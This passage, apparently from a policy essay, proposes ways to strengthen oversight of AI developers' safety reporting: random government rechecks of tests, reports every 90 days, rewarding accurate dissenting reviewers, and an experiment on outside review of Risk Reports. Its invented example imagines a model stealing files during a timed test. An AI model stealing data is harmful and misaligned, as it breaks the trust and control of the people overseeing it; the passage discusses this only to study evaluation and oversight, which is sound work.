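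Random rechecks need fewer people. After a developer submits its results, a government testing institute could pick a fifth of the most important tests at random and repeat them. The EU's Code of Practice already asks for random samples of a model's inputs and outputs, but it lets the developer choose them.

Charnock and colleagues propose a report at least every 90 days, which would make it harder for developers to avoid reporting by not doing an assessment. This would work better still if developers had to list the models their staff were using and say which ones they had not assessed. Recipients could then spot a missing assessment as easily as an overdue clinical trial.

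Reviewers who dissent need separate protection. Tetlock and Mellers suggest formal ways to reward people whose unpopular positions turn out to be right. In the invented case, each specialist could privately predict how many of the 40 files the model would steal if testers gave it ten hours, and an institute could later run that test. If the model stole 19, the specialist who had predicted 20 would have a better claim to be heard next time than colleagues who had predicted 12. Over several models, the predictions would also show whether reviewers were getting better at judging danger or just issuing more warnings.

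An experiment could test whether expecting an outside reader makes writers more careful. Anthropic can already give external reviewers different sections of a Risk Report. It could choose some sections at random, tell half of the writers at the outset that an outsider will read their work, and tell the other half only after they finish. Independent specialists could then look for errors in every first draft without knowing which writers were told in advance. One report would contain too few sections to show much, but several developers could pool their results over a year or two.
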